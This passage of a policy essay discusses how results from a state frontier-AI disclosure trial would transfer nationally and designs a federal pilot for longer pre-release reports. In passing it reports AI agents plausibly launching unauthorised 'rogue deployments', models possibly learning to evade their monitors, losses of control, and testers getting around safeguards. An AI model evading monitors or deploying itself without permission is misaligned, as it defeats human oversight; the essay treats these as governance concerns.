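If a trial identifies a disclosure duty that works, Congress would then have to judge whether it would work as well in a national law, with a different regulator, different penalties and perhaps different companies. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they apply a drug trial's results to new patients. *Transporting*, an introduction to their methods, distinguishes between applying a result to the wider population the participants came from and applying it to a different population. A national AI law could involve both, because it would bind the companies that California already regulates and possibly others that no trial had included.

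### Adjusting for known differences

Most writing on this problem lists reasons why a result might not transfer. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out what has to be true for it to transfer. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect separately for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result would be wrong for them. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, nobody has to repeat the trial:

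effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers in that group)

The result carries over because the analyst knows which difference between the cities alters the effect and can adjust for it.

The same calculation works for a disclosure duty. In this invented example, 20 firms take part in a state trial and a national law would cover 40. The duty raises the share of model releases with a complete risk report by 30 percentage points among large firms and 10 among small ones.

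| | Large firms | Small firms | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect measured in the trial | 30 points | 10 points | |
| Number of firms in the trial | 16 | 4 | 26 points |
| Number of firms in the nation | 20 | 20 | 20 points |

The adjusted forecast is an improvement of 20 points, compared with the trial's average of 26, provided that large firms elsewhere respond like the large firms in the trial.

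A national estimate adjusted for firm size can still be wrong. Suppose the duty's effect depends not on size but on whether a firm has a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. The duty adds 40 points in firms with such a team and nothing in the others. In the trial, 12 of the 16 large firms and one of the four small ones had a team, which produces the average effects of 30 and 10 points. Nationally, only 10 of the 20 large firms and five of the 20 small ones have a team, so the true effect is 15 points. Adjusting for size lowers the estimate from 26 points to 20, which removes about half of the error. The legislator would have no reason to suspect the rest unless someone had recorded which firms had a team.

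Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by replacing age with language skill, which is related to age but does not affect how people respond to the treatment. Two explanations of why the cities differ can then fit the same data but call for different adjustments, so researchers need to know how the differences arose. Pearl and Bareinboim ask them to draw a diagram of causes and mark every place where the two settings might differ. Researchers who leave a cause unmarked are claiming that it works the same way in both settings, and critics can dispute that claim. If researchers have to mark every cause, they cannot transfer any findings from one setting to the other.

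Another of their examples concerns how to measure a trial's success. Doctors may find that a drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on heart disease, and start measuring cholesterol because it is quicker. Manufacturers then look for other ways to lower cholesterol, and the link to heart disease may no longer hold. A transparency score could fail in the same way. It might track real safety work during a trial, when little depends on the score, but stop doing so once a national law gives companies a reason to raise it as cheaply as possible.

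### What else has to be in place

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is more sceptical about applying results from one place to another. According to *Randomised trials in context*, she holds that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the participants, but that the claim that it will help people elsewhere needs its own evidence.

Her reason is that causes need supporting conditions to produce their effects. *When randomization is not enough* applies this view to beta blockers, drugs that always have the capacity to reduce the heart's demand for oxygen. Whether patients benefit depends on the conditions around them, including the health system.

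A transparency report can inform people, but it makes them safer only if a reader can understand the test results and act on them, such as a customer who can switch suppliers or an official who can investigate. In Gujarat, the audits worked alongside a regulator that sometimes cut off a factory's electricity. The trial did not measure what the same audits achieve without such a regulator, so reweighting the results for a different mix of factories would not show it.

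### Favourable first sites

The best evidence on how far early results mislead comes from trials of letters designed to cut household electricity use. The letters, produced by the US company Opower, compared a household's use with its neighbours' and suggested ways to save. Utilities adopted them one after another, nearly always as randomised trials, since it is easy to leave some households off a mailing list. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households and 58 utilities, to see how well the first ten predicted the rest.

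At the first ten sites, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. At the next 101, the average saving was 1.26%, roughly a quarter less. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households from the early sites and two standard methods to adjust for differences such as house size and heating, but the resulting forecasts were still 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. One method made the forecast worse than no adjustment, mainly because the later sites had more homes with electric heating, which should have saved more. Errors of this size would overstate a national programme's first-year savings by between $560 million and $920 million.

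The early sites were favourable, but nobody chose them to inflate the results. Utilities whose customers were richer and more environmentally minded were keener to try the letters, and those customers also responded more. Many utilities began with heavy users, who had more to save, and added other households later. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked, and then got smaller savings. Allcott points out that starting with the most responsive households is a sensible way to spend a limited budget. He doubts that even 111 trials are enough for an unbiased national forecast.

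Results from the letters should have transferred easily, because the letters were nearly the same everywhere. A state disclosure law could change more if it were adopted nationally, since Congress can rewrite the text and assign it to a different agency. Still, the letters saved electricity at all 111 sites, by between 0.5% and 2.6%. The direction of the effect transferred even though its size did not, and for some decisions knowing the direction is enough.

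Medicine has a similar problem with who takes part in trials. Allcott describes two large trials of neck artery surgery in the 1990s that admitted only experienced surgeons whose patients had low death rates. After the trials succeeded, use of the surgery nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part. A disclosure trial limited to the companies with the best compliance departments could mislead Congress in the same way.

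### The same contract from a different employer

The Opower trials compared different customers receiving the same letter, while a trial in Kenya compared different organisations running the same programme. Earlier studies in several countries had found that children learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, outside the permanent civil service. The Kenyan government planned to do this nationwide. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot in 192 state primary schools, divided at random into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher. The Ministry of Education ran the programme in the second group and the charity World Vision ran it in the third, with identical contracts.

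Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, but the effect in the ministry's schools was indistinguishable from zero. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap.

Bold and colleagues offer two explanations, both more tentative than their main result. The ministry paid its teachers later and visited their schools less often, and scores improved less where pay was late. The plan to hire 18,000 contract teachers also alarmed the national teachers' union, which demanded that they get permanent jobs. Teachers who expect a permanent job have less reason to worry about contract renewal, and the programme was supposed to work through that worry. A small charity programme would not have provoked the union's campaign, which seems to have had this effect only on teachers employed by the government.

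Under political pressure, the government hired the 18,000 teachers in October 2010, four months after the pilot began and before its results were in, on two-year contracts that could not be renewed. It also did not use the version that worked best in the pilot, which combined higher pay with training for parents to oversee the teacher. That version raised scores by 0.4 standard deviations, although only 16 schools had tried it.

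The study shows that a trial's results can depend on who runs it, and how a trial can test for this. If only the charity had taken part, the Kenyan trial would have looked like another success. The problem became visible because the ministry had its own group of schools. Bold and colleagues do not conclude that governments always fail to expand successful trials, and cite deworming campaigns as a case where a small success grew into a large public programme.

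### Officials who want the trial to succeed

China has tested policies locally before adopting them nationally more systematically than perhaps any other country. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 54% of them led to a national policy. Wang and Yang found that officials chose favourable sites, that local politicians made efforts they did not repeat later, and that the central government failed to allow fully for either. The figures here come from the working paper, and the version published in 2025 has the same three main findings.

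China's planning agency wants test sites to be fairly representative of the country, but in 81% of the experiments the sites were richer on average than the places left out. Politicians involved in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted, which gave them a reason to take part where success was likely. Ministers also favoured provinces where they had once worked. Sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when it invited volunteers.

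Local governments spent about 5% more on a policy area while they were testing a policy in it. When the same policies became national, places that had not been test sites did not increase their spending in this way. Wang and Yang estimate that the policies' effects on local economic growth were 74% smaller outside the test sites than in them. That figure combines the effects of site selection, extra effort and other differences in how officials carried out the policies, so it cannot be used as a general estimate of how much a pilot's results will shrink at national scale.

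Most worryingly, the central government was more likely to adopt a policy nationally when a test site had a windfall from land sales, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy. Officials apparently saw a good local result and credited the policy. In one long experiment that gave counties more control over their budgets, richer counties gained and poorer ones lost. Because the early sites were mostly rich, the first results looked much better than the results of a national programme would have been.

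Political careers in the United States work differently from those in China, and Wang and Yang cite research that found little favourable selection among the American states that lead on new policies. But a governor who wants Congress to copy a state law has some of the same motives as a Chinese mayor who wants a promotion. The state might give its new disclosure office its best staff for the first two years, and a federal agency would not have to match that staffing.

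### From a state to the whole country

Six conditions decide how far a state's experience with frontier AI disclosure would carry over.

A state law such as SB 53 binds nearly every company that a national law would, so a legislature has little need to guess how companies outside the trial would behave. Opower's early trials lacked this advantage because its first utilities were a favourable minority, and a trial that relies on volunteers, as the OECD's did, lacks it too.

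A public report reaches readers in every state, so their response during a state trial is already partly national. A federal duty might therefore add little. Suppose a state law raises the share of releases with a complete report from 60% to 90%. A later, identical federal law might leave the share at 90% because companies are already complying. The trial would have correctly measured what the duty achieves, but Congress would be wrong to expect another 30 points. Uniform national rules can also have drawbacks. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) found in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that China's turn towards central control after 2013 reduced useful local adaptation. Local adaptation matters less for a report on a model that is the same in every state.

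Federal officials with security clearances could compare a company's report with the government's own classified tests of cyber capabilities. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such tests, so a state trial probably understates how many omissions a national regulator could catch. The public might gain less, because companies might have to leave classified results out of their published reports.

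Kenya's ministry and World Vision used the same contract and got different results, and two governments could likewise get different results from the same disclosure law. California's attorney general has been willing to issue subpoenas and sue. A federal agency with the same legal powers might have fewer investigators, or superiors who want good relations with the industry. Or it might have more engineers and larger fines available. Nobody can tell which from the text of the law or from a state's results.

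If computing power gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations, and some will have no compliance staff. If the trial included only large developers, its results cannot be reweighted to represent small ones, because it has no data on them. A foreign company with no American offices or assets may not fear an American fine. The audit of the EU's training-data summaries found only one Chinese developer, so a legislature should not assume that foreign companies will respond as OpenAI or Google did.

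A result can also fail to carry over from one year to the next in the same place, because the models change. Companies might learn to describe the risks of a single model well, and then have to report on hundreds of agents working together, as OpenAI's did in the July attack. Evaluators can partly allow for this by recording what kind of model each report covers and checking whether results differ between kinds, but they cannot do this for kinds of model first built after the trial ended.

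### Which results would carry over

These conditions affect some results much more than others.

| What the trial measured | Likely to transfer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether companies understand the form | Yes | The same lawyers would read the same questions |
| What a report costs to prepare | Mostly | The same staff would write it, and one report can satisfy several governments |
| Whether the duty deters unsafe practices | No | It depends on the regulator and the penalties |
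| Whether companies would be honest under heavier penalties | No | The trial never applied those penalties |
| Whether companies delay or change a release | No | It depends on competition and on how dangerous the model is |

Clarity transfers because it depends on the document and its readers, and a national law would change neither if Congress kept the wording.

A trial should record the cost of a company's first report separately from the cost of later ones. A company that spent $300,000 on its first report, mostly to set up a system for collecting test results, might spend only $100,000 on the next. If Congress used the first figure, it would overestimate the company's continuing costs. If it used the second, it would leave out most of what a newcomer has to spend on setup. Both figures apply nationally only if the national form requires roughly the same information as the trial.

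Deterrence is harder to extrapolate because companies may not respond to penalties in proportion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer would lose $5 million in sales by publishing an alarming test result and has a 10% chance of being caught if it hides it. With a maximum fine of $1 million, hiding the result would cost an average of $100,000, far less than publishing it. With a fine of $100 million, hiding it would cost an average of $10 million, and publishing would be less expensive. In this example, any fine below $50 million would look useless in a trial, so Congress would be wrong to conclude from a state's small fines that larger ones wouldn't work.

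Success under small fines wouldn't show that the rules would work nationally either. Companies might have been honest to protect their reputation, or because they knew legislators were watching and hoped to avoid a stricter law. The second motive would disappear once the national law passed. Heavier fines would also give companies more reason to keep their safety frameworks vague, an effect that would barely show in a state trial with light penalties.

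Release decisions depend on even more factors outside the law. If only some developers had to publish, one that delayed a model to fix a problem could lose customers to rivals without that duty. If the law bound every developer, rivals might have to pause too, and a delay would do less harm to its business. A company months ahead of its competitors can also wait more easily than one with rivals close behind. A state trial might include two or three such decisions, each about a different model in a different market, and the next one could easily go the other way.

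## Designing a pilot and its evaluation

Congress would learn most from a pilot that measures results likely to hold nationally, such as whether officials can use a report and how often its claims turn out to be wrong. The illustrative pilot described here assumes that six companies count as large developers, and its numbers are invented except where the text names a source.

### The question and the statute

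Large developers already publish transparency reports because California requires them to, so a federal pilot cannot show how they would behave without any disclosure duty. It can test whether officials who receive a longer report before release find problems they would have missed with the kind of report California requires, and whether developers then fix those problems.

Each developer would file the longer report with CAISI 14 days before publicly releasing a new frontier model. It would contain everything in a California report, plus the settings of each safety test, the results before and after engineers added safeguards, and the methods staff used to try to defeat those safeguards.

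The settings matter because test results are hard to compare without them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 52% of cases. The results are not only from safety tests, but an official checking a safety claim would face the same difficulty. If the official's score differed from the developer's, the cause could be a false report or just a different setting.

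Because a court ruled against the SEC's fee pilot, an act of Congress is the safest legal basis for this one. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could add the pilot when they reintroduce their bill. It is less clear which committee would handle it, because some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a separate House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. The statute should leave state disclosure laws in force, since the pilot will be compared with California's report.

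Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and judged transparency the easiest part to set up, because companies and states already have templates. But she found that the proposal left out most of what officials would need to run it: which fields to fill in, how often to report, where to file, and who would settle disputes about redactions. The pilot's statute would have to specify all four before the first report was due.

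### Why not split the companies into two groups?

The obvious design is a lottery that picks three of the six developers to file the longer report. There are 20 possible draws, all equally likely. The most convincing result would be for all three developers with the longer report to do better than all three without it. If the longer report made no difference, one draw in 20 would still produce that result by luck, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the duty had no effect, and "one-sided" means that only improvements count.) If one developer without the longer report outperforms just one that has it, the p-value rises to 0.10.

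There are 70 ways to assign four of eight developers to the treatment group, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 70, or about 0.014. But Khan puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. There are only ten ways to split five into groups of two and three, so even a perfect result would have a p-value of 0.10. A perfect result is also unlikely, because the companies differed so much in openness before any trial.

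Varying the form across releases avoids some of these problems. If each of the six developers releases two models during the pilot, a coin toss can decide which of the two gets the longer report. That gives 64 possible assignments, and each company serves as its own comparison. The method assumes that the two models are similar and that work done for one does not carry over to the other. A company that has filed the longer report for its first model also knows that its second will need only the short version, so it could save its riskiest model for that release.

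With staggered starts, every developer eventually files the longer report, but officials draw lots to decide the order. Six developers can be split into three waves of two in 90 different ways, so a perfect result could have a p-value as low as about 0.011. This assumes that nothing else changes the companies' behavior between waves and that those still waiting do not improve early. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face came just before the second wave, the companies' reaction to it could easily be mistaken for an effect of the report.

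In a seeded check, the evaluator tests officials by planting known errors in copies of old reports and recording how many they catch. Using old reports ensures that nobody acts on a planted error in a live case. Suppose the officials catch 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, and also find 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reports contained about 15 real errors, and the officials missed about three. Real errors may well be harder to spot, in which case the officials missed more.

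The evaluator can also compare individual cases. Before the pilot begins, it lists the evidence, such as a dated engineering ticket or the minutes of a release meeting, that would distinguish a change caused by the report from one the company was already making. It then looks for that evidence in every case, including those where nothing changed. This works only if the records are complete, so the statute should require companies and officials to keep them. Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, likewise kept approval decisions and audit logs as evidence, because informal trials of AI tools had been hard to compare.

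### Two teams read about the same model

In the illustrative pilot, every developer files the longer report for every release, and only the amount that officials read varies. CAISI has two review teams, and for each release a coin toss decides which team gets the full text and which gets a version cut down to California's requirements. The teams work separately and send their questions through the evaluator, so the developer does not know which team asked each question.

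Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring system caught 97% of attempts to misuse a model. The team with the short version of the disclosure sees a summary of this result and asks no questions. The team with the longer version also sees that every attempt was in English, and asks about other languages. The developer reruns the test in Spanish and Hindi, finds that the monitor misses half the attempts, and fixes it before release. The evaluator credits the fix to the longer version.

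This design compares two readings of the same model, so differences between companies no longer matter much. The coin toss balances differences in skill between the teams. Nobody loses protection because of the experiment, since the developer receives both teams' questions. The pilot also tests CAISI, which would probably receive the reports under a national law. The Kenyan trial showed that it is important to test the office that would do the job.

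A serious weakness of the design is that it misses changes developers make before filing. A developer that knows it must list the languages it tested may add tests in Spanish and Hindi. Neither team would then find anything to ask about, and the longer report would look useless even though it had prompted the extra tests. The evaluator would have to look for such changes in the companies' dated test records, using the structured case comparison. That evidence would be weaker than evidence from the comparison between teams.

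Twelve months should allow two releases from each of the six developers, or 12 in all. If releases came more slowly, the pilot would run until the twelfth release or for 18 months, whichever came first.

### From a report to a safer model

The pilot needs to measure each step from writing a report to making a model safer, because a failure at any step could explain a poor final result.

| Step | Measure |
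|---|---|
| The developer writes the report | Staff hours, counted separately for the first report and later ones |
| The report is accurate | Share of randomly chosen claims that checkers find materially wrong |
| Officials understand it | Questions that bring out relevant information missing from the report |
| The developer responds | Changes made before release because of a question |
| The model becomes safer | Share of those changes that still work when outside testers try the same attack after release |

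If officials asked many good questions but developers changed nothing, Congress would know that the form was adequate and the regulator lacked influence. If developers made changes that failed on retesting, the fixes would be the problem. Most of these measures would be new, because the audits of published documents mainly checked whether reports existed and were complete.

Checkers would need to run each test with the developer's own settings before calling a claim wrong. The count of questions should exclude any the report already answers, or a confused team would score better than a competent one. The table leaves out serious incidents because too few would probably occur during the pilot to compare.

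There is some evidence that the later steps can work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. American and British government testers also found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. But these testers had access to the systems themselves. The pilot would test whether officials can achieve anything similar from a document.

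### Models used inside the company

A report filed 14 days before release comes late if staff have already been using the model for months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before announcing it. Internal models may also have access to the company's code and training systems, and staff sometimes use versions without the usual safety filters.

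California already requires developers to provide confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but largely lets them decide what to include. Charnock and colleagues propose specific content in four categories. Their proposal covers any model that does work shaping the company's own AI research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, even if the public can also use it.

| Category | Example | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure | Remedy |
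|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones at hacking | Outsiders learn of a jump in ability early | Competitors learn the research strategy and may speed up their own work | Delay publication or give only broad figures |
| Usage | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Officials can judge how far an unnoticed error might spread | Rivals learn how the company works, and the public may object to weak oversight | Publish a summary and give regulators the details |
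| Safety measures | Whether staff tested if the model could fool its monitors | Experts can point out weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to evade the monitors | Redact the public version and share the rest securely |
| Governance | Who may use the models, and for what | Outsiders can see who controls powerful systems | Companies may avoid examining themselves, or excuse their own practices by pointing to weaker rivals | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

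Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that they think offer much information at little cost. Developers would describe the worrying behavior they monitor for and how they plan to respond to it, the gap between their internal and public models, the safety measures they use, and how human experts review changes to the training process. The pilot would use these four, since a short list is easier to evaluate. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the figures on human review may belong in the private report, because those figures could expose gaps in oversight.

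They would have companies report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Fixed dates are easier to enforce, while reports triggered by a change are more informative but rely on the company to notice it. Delaney and colleagues would vary the length of the reports, so that a company whose risks had hardly changed could mostly confirm its previous one.

Internal use continues between releases, so reports on it would need a different evaluation from release reports. Two developers would start filing in the first month, two in the fourth and two in the seventh. The evaluator would compare how often companies changed their internal safeguards before and after they started filing. It would also check whether any weakness behind a later incident had appeared in an earlier report.

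Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could not easily verify such reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a false statement leaves a written record. That seems too optimistic, because a written record deters lying only if someone later obtains the facts that contradict it. OpenAI's reported count of more than 80 losses of control came out only through a state investigation. The pilot should therefore give the evaluator access to incident logs. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate staff time or other costs, but they expect most of the work to come in the initial setup, which the pilot could test by counting staff hours.

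### Who may read what

The pilot would sort information into three levels of access.

| Level | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Main test results, safeguards in general terms, and a label for each redaction | Anyone, from the day of release |
| Confidential | The complete report, with trade secrets and full test settings | CAISI's reviewers and the evaluator |
| Restricted | Working attack methods and defences against dishonest staff | A few cleared officials, on secure terminals that prevent copying |

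The cut-down version used in the experiment would also be confidential, even though most of it would later become public. Delaney and colleagues recommend a separate confidential annex on insider threats, since a public account of the defences could guide a malicious employee. They consider reports on the model's own misbehavior more suitable for a public summary.

A company allowed to redact trade secrets might also hide embarrassing results by calling them trade secrets. Khan warns that the permitted categories are "broad enough to absorb almost anything", and that an annual audit of a company's compliance with its own framework would not catch this. She recommends filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and naming someone to rule on disputed redactions. In the pilot, an administrative judge with a security clearance would rule within ten working days, and the disputed text would stay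 redacted until then. CAISI would already have the full report, so a slow ruling would delay publication but not the safety review. This arrangement would create a specialist post with little to do in some months, and a judge without technical training might defer to the company.

If access is restricted so that nobody can copy the attack methods, later researchers cannot check the evaluator's conclusions about them. The evaluator should at least publish how many of its findings rest on restricted material.

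### An evaluator that companies cannot dismiss

CAISI should not evaluate the pilot, because its staff would be judging their own work and its budget might depend on the result. The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, could evaluate it instead, using hired technical testers. Khan points out that with so few laboratories, government staff could carry out the assessments without waiting for a private auditing industry to develop. The government would need to pay enough to compete with AI companies for experts, and she considers hiring them a tighter limit than computing power.

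METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest precedent for such a pilot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. It concluded that internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The four competitors accepted this access within a few months, and none had a right to approve the public report.

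METR also acknowledges the compromises that cooperation involved. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither central nor easy to defend. It takes no payment for risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but it evidently still depends on companies, which have provided access and free use of their models.

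The pilot's statute would remove most of that dependence by giving the evaluator a legal right of access and barring companies from leaving. Companies would see a draft a week before publication, as they did with METR, and could correct its facts but not its conclusions. Compulsion would reduce goodwill, and a company that shares information voluntarily may explain things that a legal demand would never bring out.

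### Gaming, candour and too many reports

If the evaluation rewards fixes prompted by officials, developers can manipulate the result. A company that wanted the pilot to succeed could leave a known fault in place until a reviewer asked about it, then repair it to look responsive. A company that wanted the pilot to fail could fix everything just before filing. To limit this, each developer would file a sealed list of known faults and planned repairs with its report, and the evaluator would not count fixes already on the list. Leaking the list would be dangerous, so it would be held at the restricted level. A company could still omit a fault, but it would be easier to prove that its list was false than that it had acted in bad faith.

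Developers that report honestly also need some protection. If a developer discloses a failed safeguard and the attorney general uses the report to fine it, other developers will disclose less. The statute could bar federal penalties based only on a fault that the company repaired promptly and reported before anyone else found it. The protection would not cover false statements or harm to other people. Some companies would still escape punishment for real negligence, and Congress would have to accept that in order to learn about it. States could still enforce their own laws unless the federal statute prevented it.

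Companies may also over-report. If they fear missing a reportable event, they may send in everything, and reviewers with 14 days may miss the one page that matters. Definitions alone may not solve this soon. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan writes that four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The pilot would let companies enter minor events as single lines in a quarterly log and write full reports only for serious ones. Some companies would log serious events as minor, so the evaluator would investigate a random sample of the entries.

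Reviewers may also miss their deadline. In OpenAI's proposal, a developer may release its model if CAISI does so. Khan objects that oversight would then be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. The pilot would not include an extension, because a power to delay release goes beyond disclosure. If a team failed to finish in 14 days, the release would still count in the results, and questions sent too late would get no credit. Congress would then see how the office performs with its actual staff.

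### The decision rule

The evaluator would publish its rule for comparing the two versions before the first report arrived, so that nobody could choose a standard to fit the results. A fix would count as confirmed if it was missing from the sealed list and worked on retesting. For each release, the evaluator would count the confirmed fixes that only one team's questions had prompted. The version whose team had more of these would be scored as better for that release, and ties would be left out of the comparison.

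If the version made no difference, each remaining release would be equally likely to favor the longer or the shorter one. Five wins to none for the longer version would then happen one time in 32. The longer version would pass under the rule with that result, and also with seven wins to one, nine to two, or anything more one-sided. If it were no better than the shorter one, it would pass less than 4% of the time.

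Even a useful longer version could fail the pilot's test. If the longer version won half of all releases and the shorter one never won, the pilot would have about an 81% chance of detecting the difference. If the longer version won only a quarter, the chance would be about 16%. A pilot with twelve releases can therefore detect a large benefit but will usually miss a modest one, and Congress should know this before it reads the result.

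| Result after 12 releases | What follows |
|---|---|
| The longer version wins by the required margin and takes no more than 400 extra staff hours per report after the first | It becomes a national duty |
| It wins by the margin but takes longer to write | It becomes a national duty without the sections that led to no fixes |
| It leads by at least three releases but falls short of the margin | The pilot continues for six months |
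| Any other result | The longer report lapses and state duties continue |

The statute would give the result automatic effect, although a later Congress could repeal it. Without that, a successful pilot might simply expire.

Under a separate rule for accuracy, checkers would test ten random claims from each report, 120 in all. If more than 10% were materially wrong, any national duty would include independent checks. The threshold is approximate because 12 errors in 120 claims would be consistent with a true error rate of about 6% to 17%, and perhaps a wider range if most of the errors came from one company.

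Counting fixes would give a trivial fix the same weight as a vital one. A panel would therefore grade how serious each fault was, without knowing which team had asked each question. If the longer version led to a fix for even one fault that could have caused a catastrophe, the pilot would continue instead of lapsing.

### Ending early, extending or going straight to law

The evaluator would wait until the twelfth release to calculate the score, because checking after every release would make a chance success more likely. An extension would add a second check, which also raises that risk, so passing after an extension would require a wider margin: 7 wins to 0, 9 to 1, 11 to 2, or 13 to 3. This would keep the risk of passing a useless report under 5% across both checks. Only one extension would be allowed.

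Some problems would justify pausing or changing parts of the pilot sooner. If confidential material leaked, CAISI would stop collecting it until an outside security team had found and closed the gap. If reviewers caught fewer than half the planted errors in two successive rounds, the evaluator would suspend the comparison, because neither version can help people who cannot spot mistakes. If fewer than four developers had released a model by the ninth month, the evaluator would rely on case comparison instead of waiting for data it was unlikely to get.

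A faster route to law would apply if a frontier model caused death or serious injury, or broke into another organisation's systems, as in the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control inside a company's own test environment would not be enough, because it seems to happen too often. The evaluator would have 14 days to confirm the basic facts, but would not have to decide who was to blame. The longer report would then be mandatory for every frontier developer for a year.

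This duty would expire after that year unless the longer version had met the margin by then or Congress voted to keep it. The sponsors of a permanent law would still need the pilot's results to know whether the longer report helps. The comparison could continue to provide those results after the longer report became law, because the developer receives both teams' questions whichever version each team reads.
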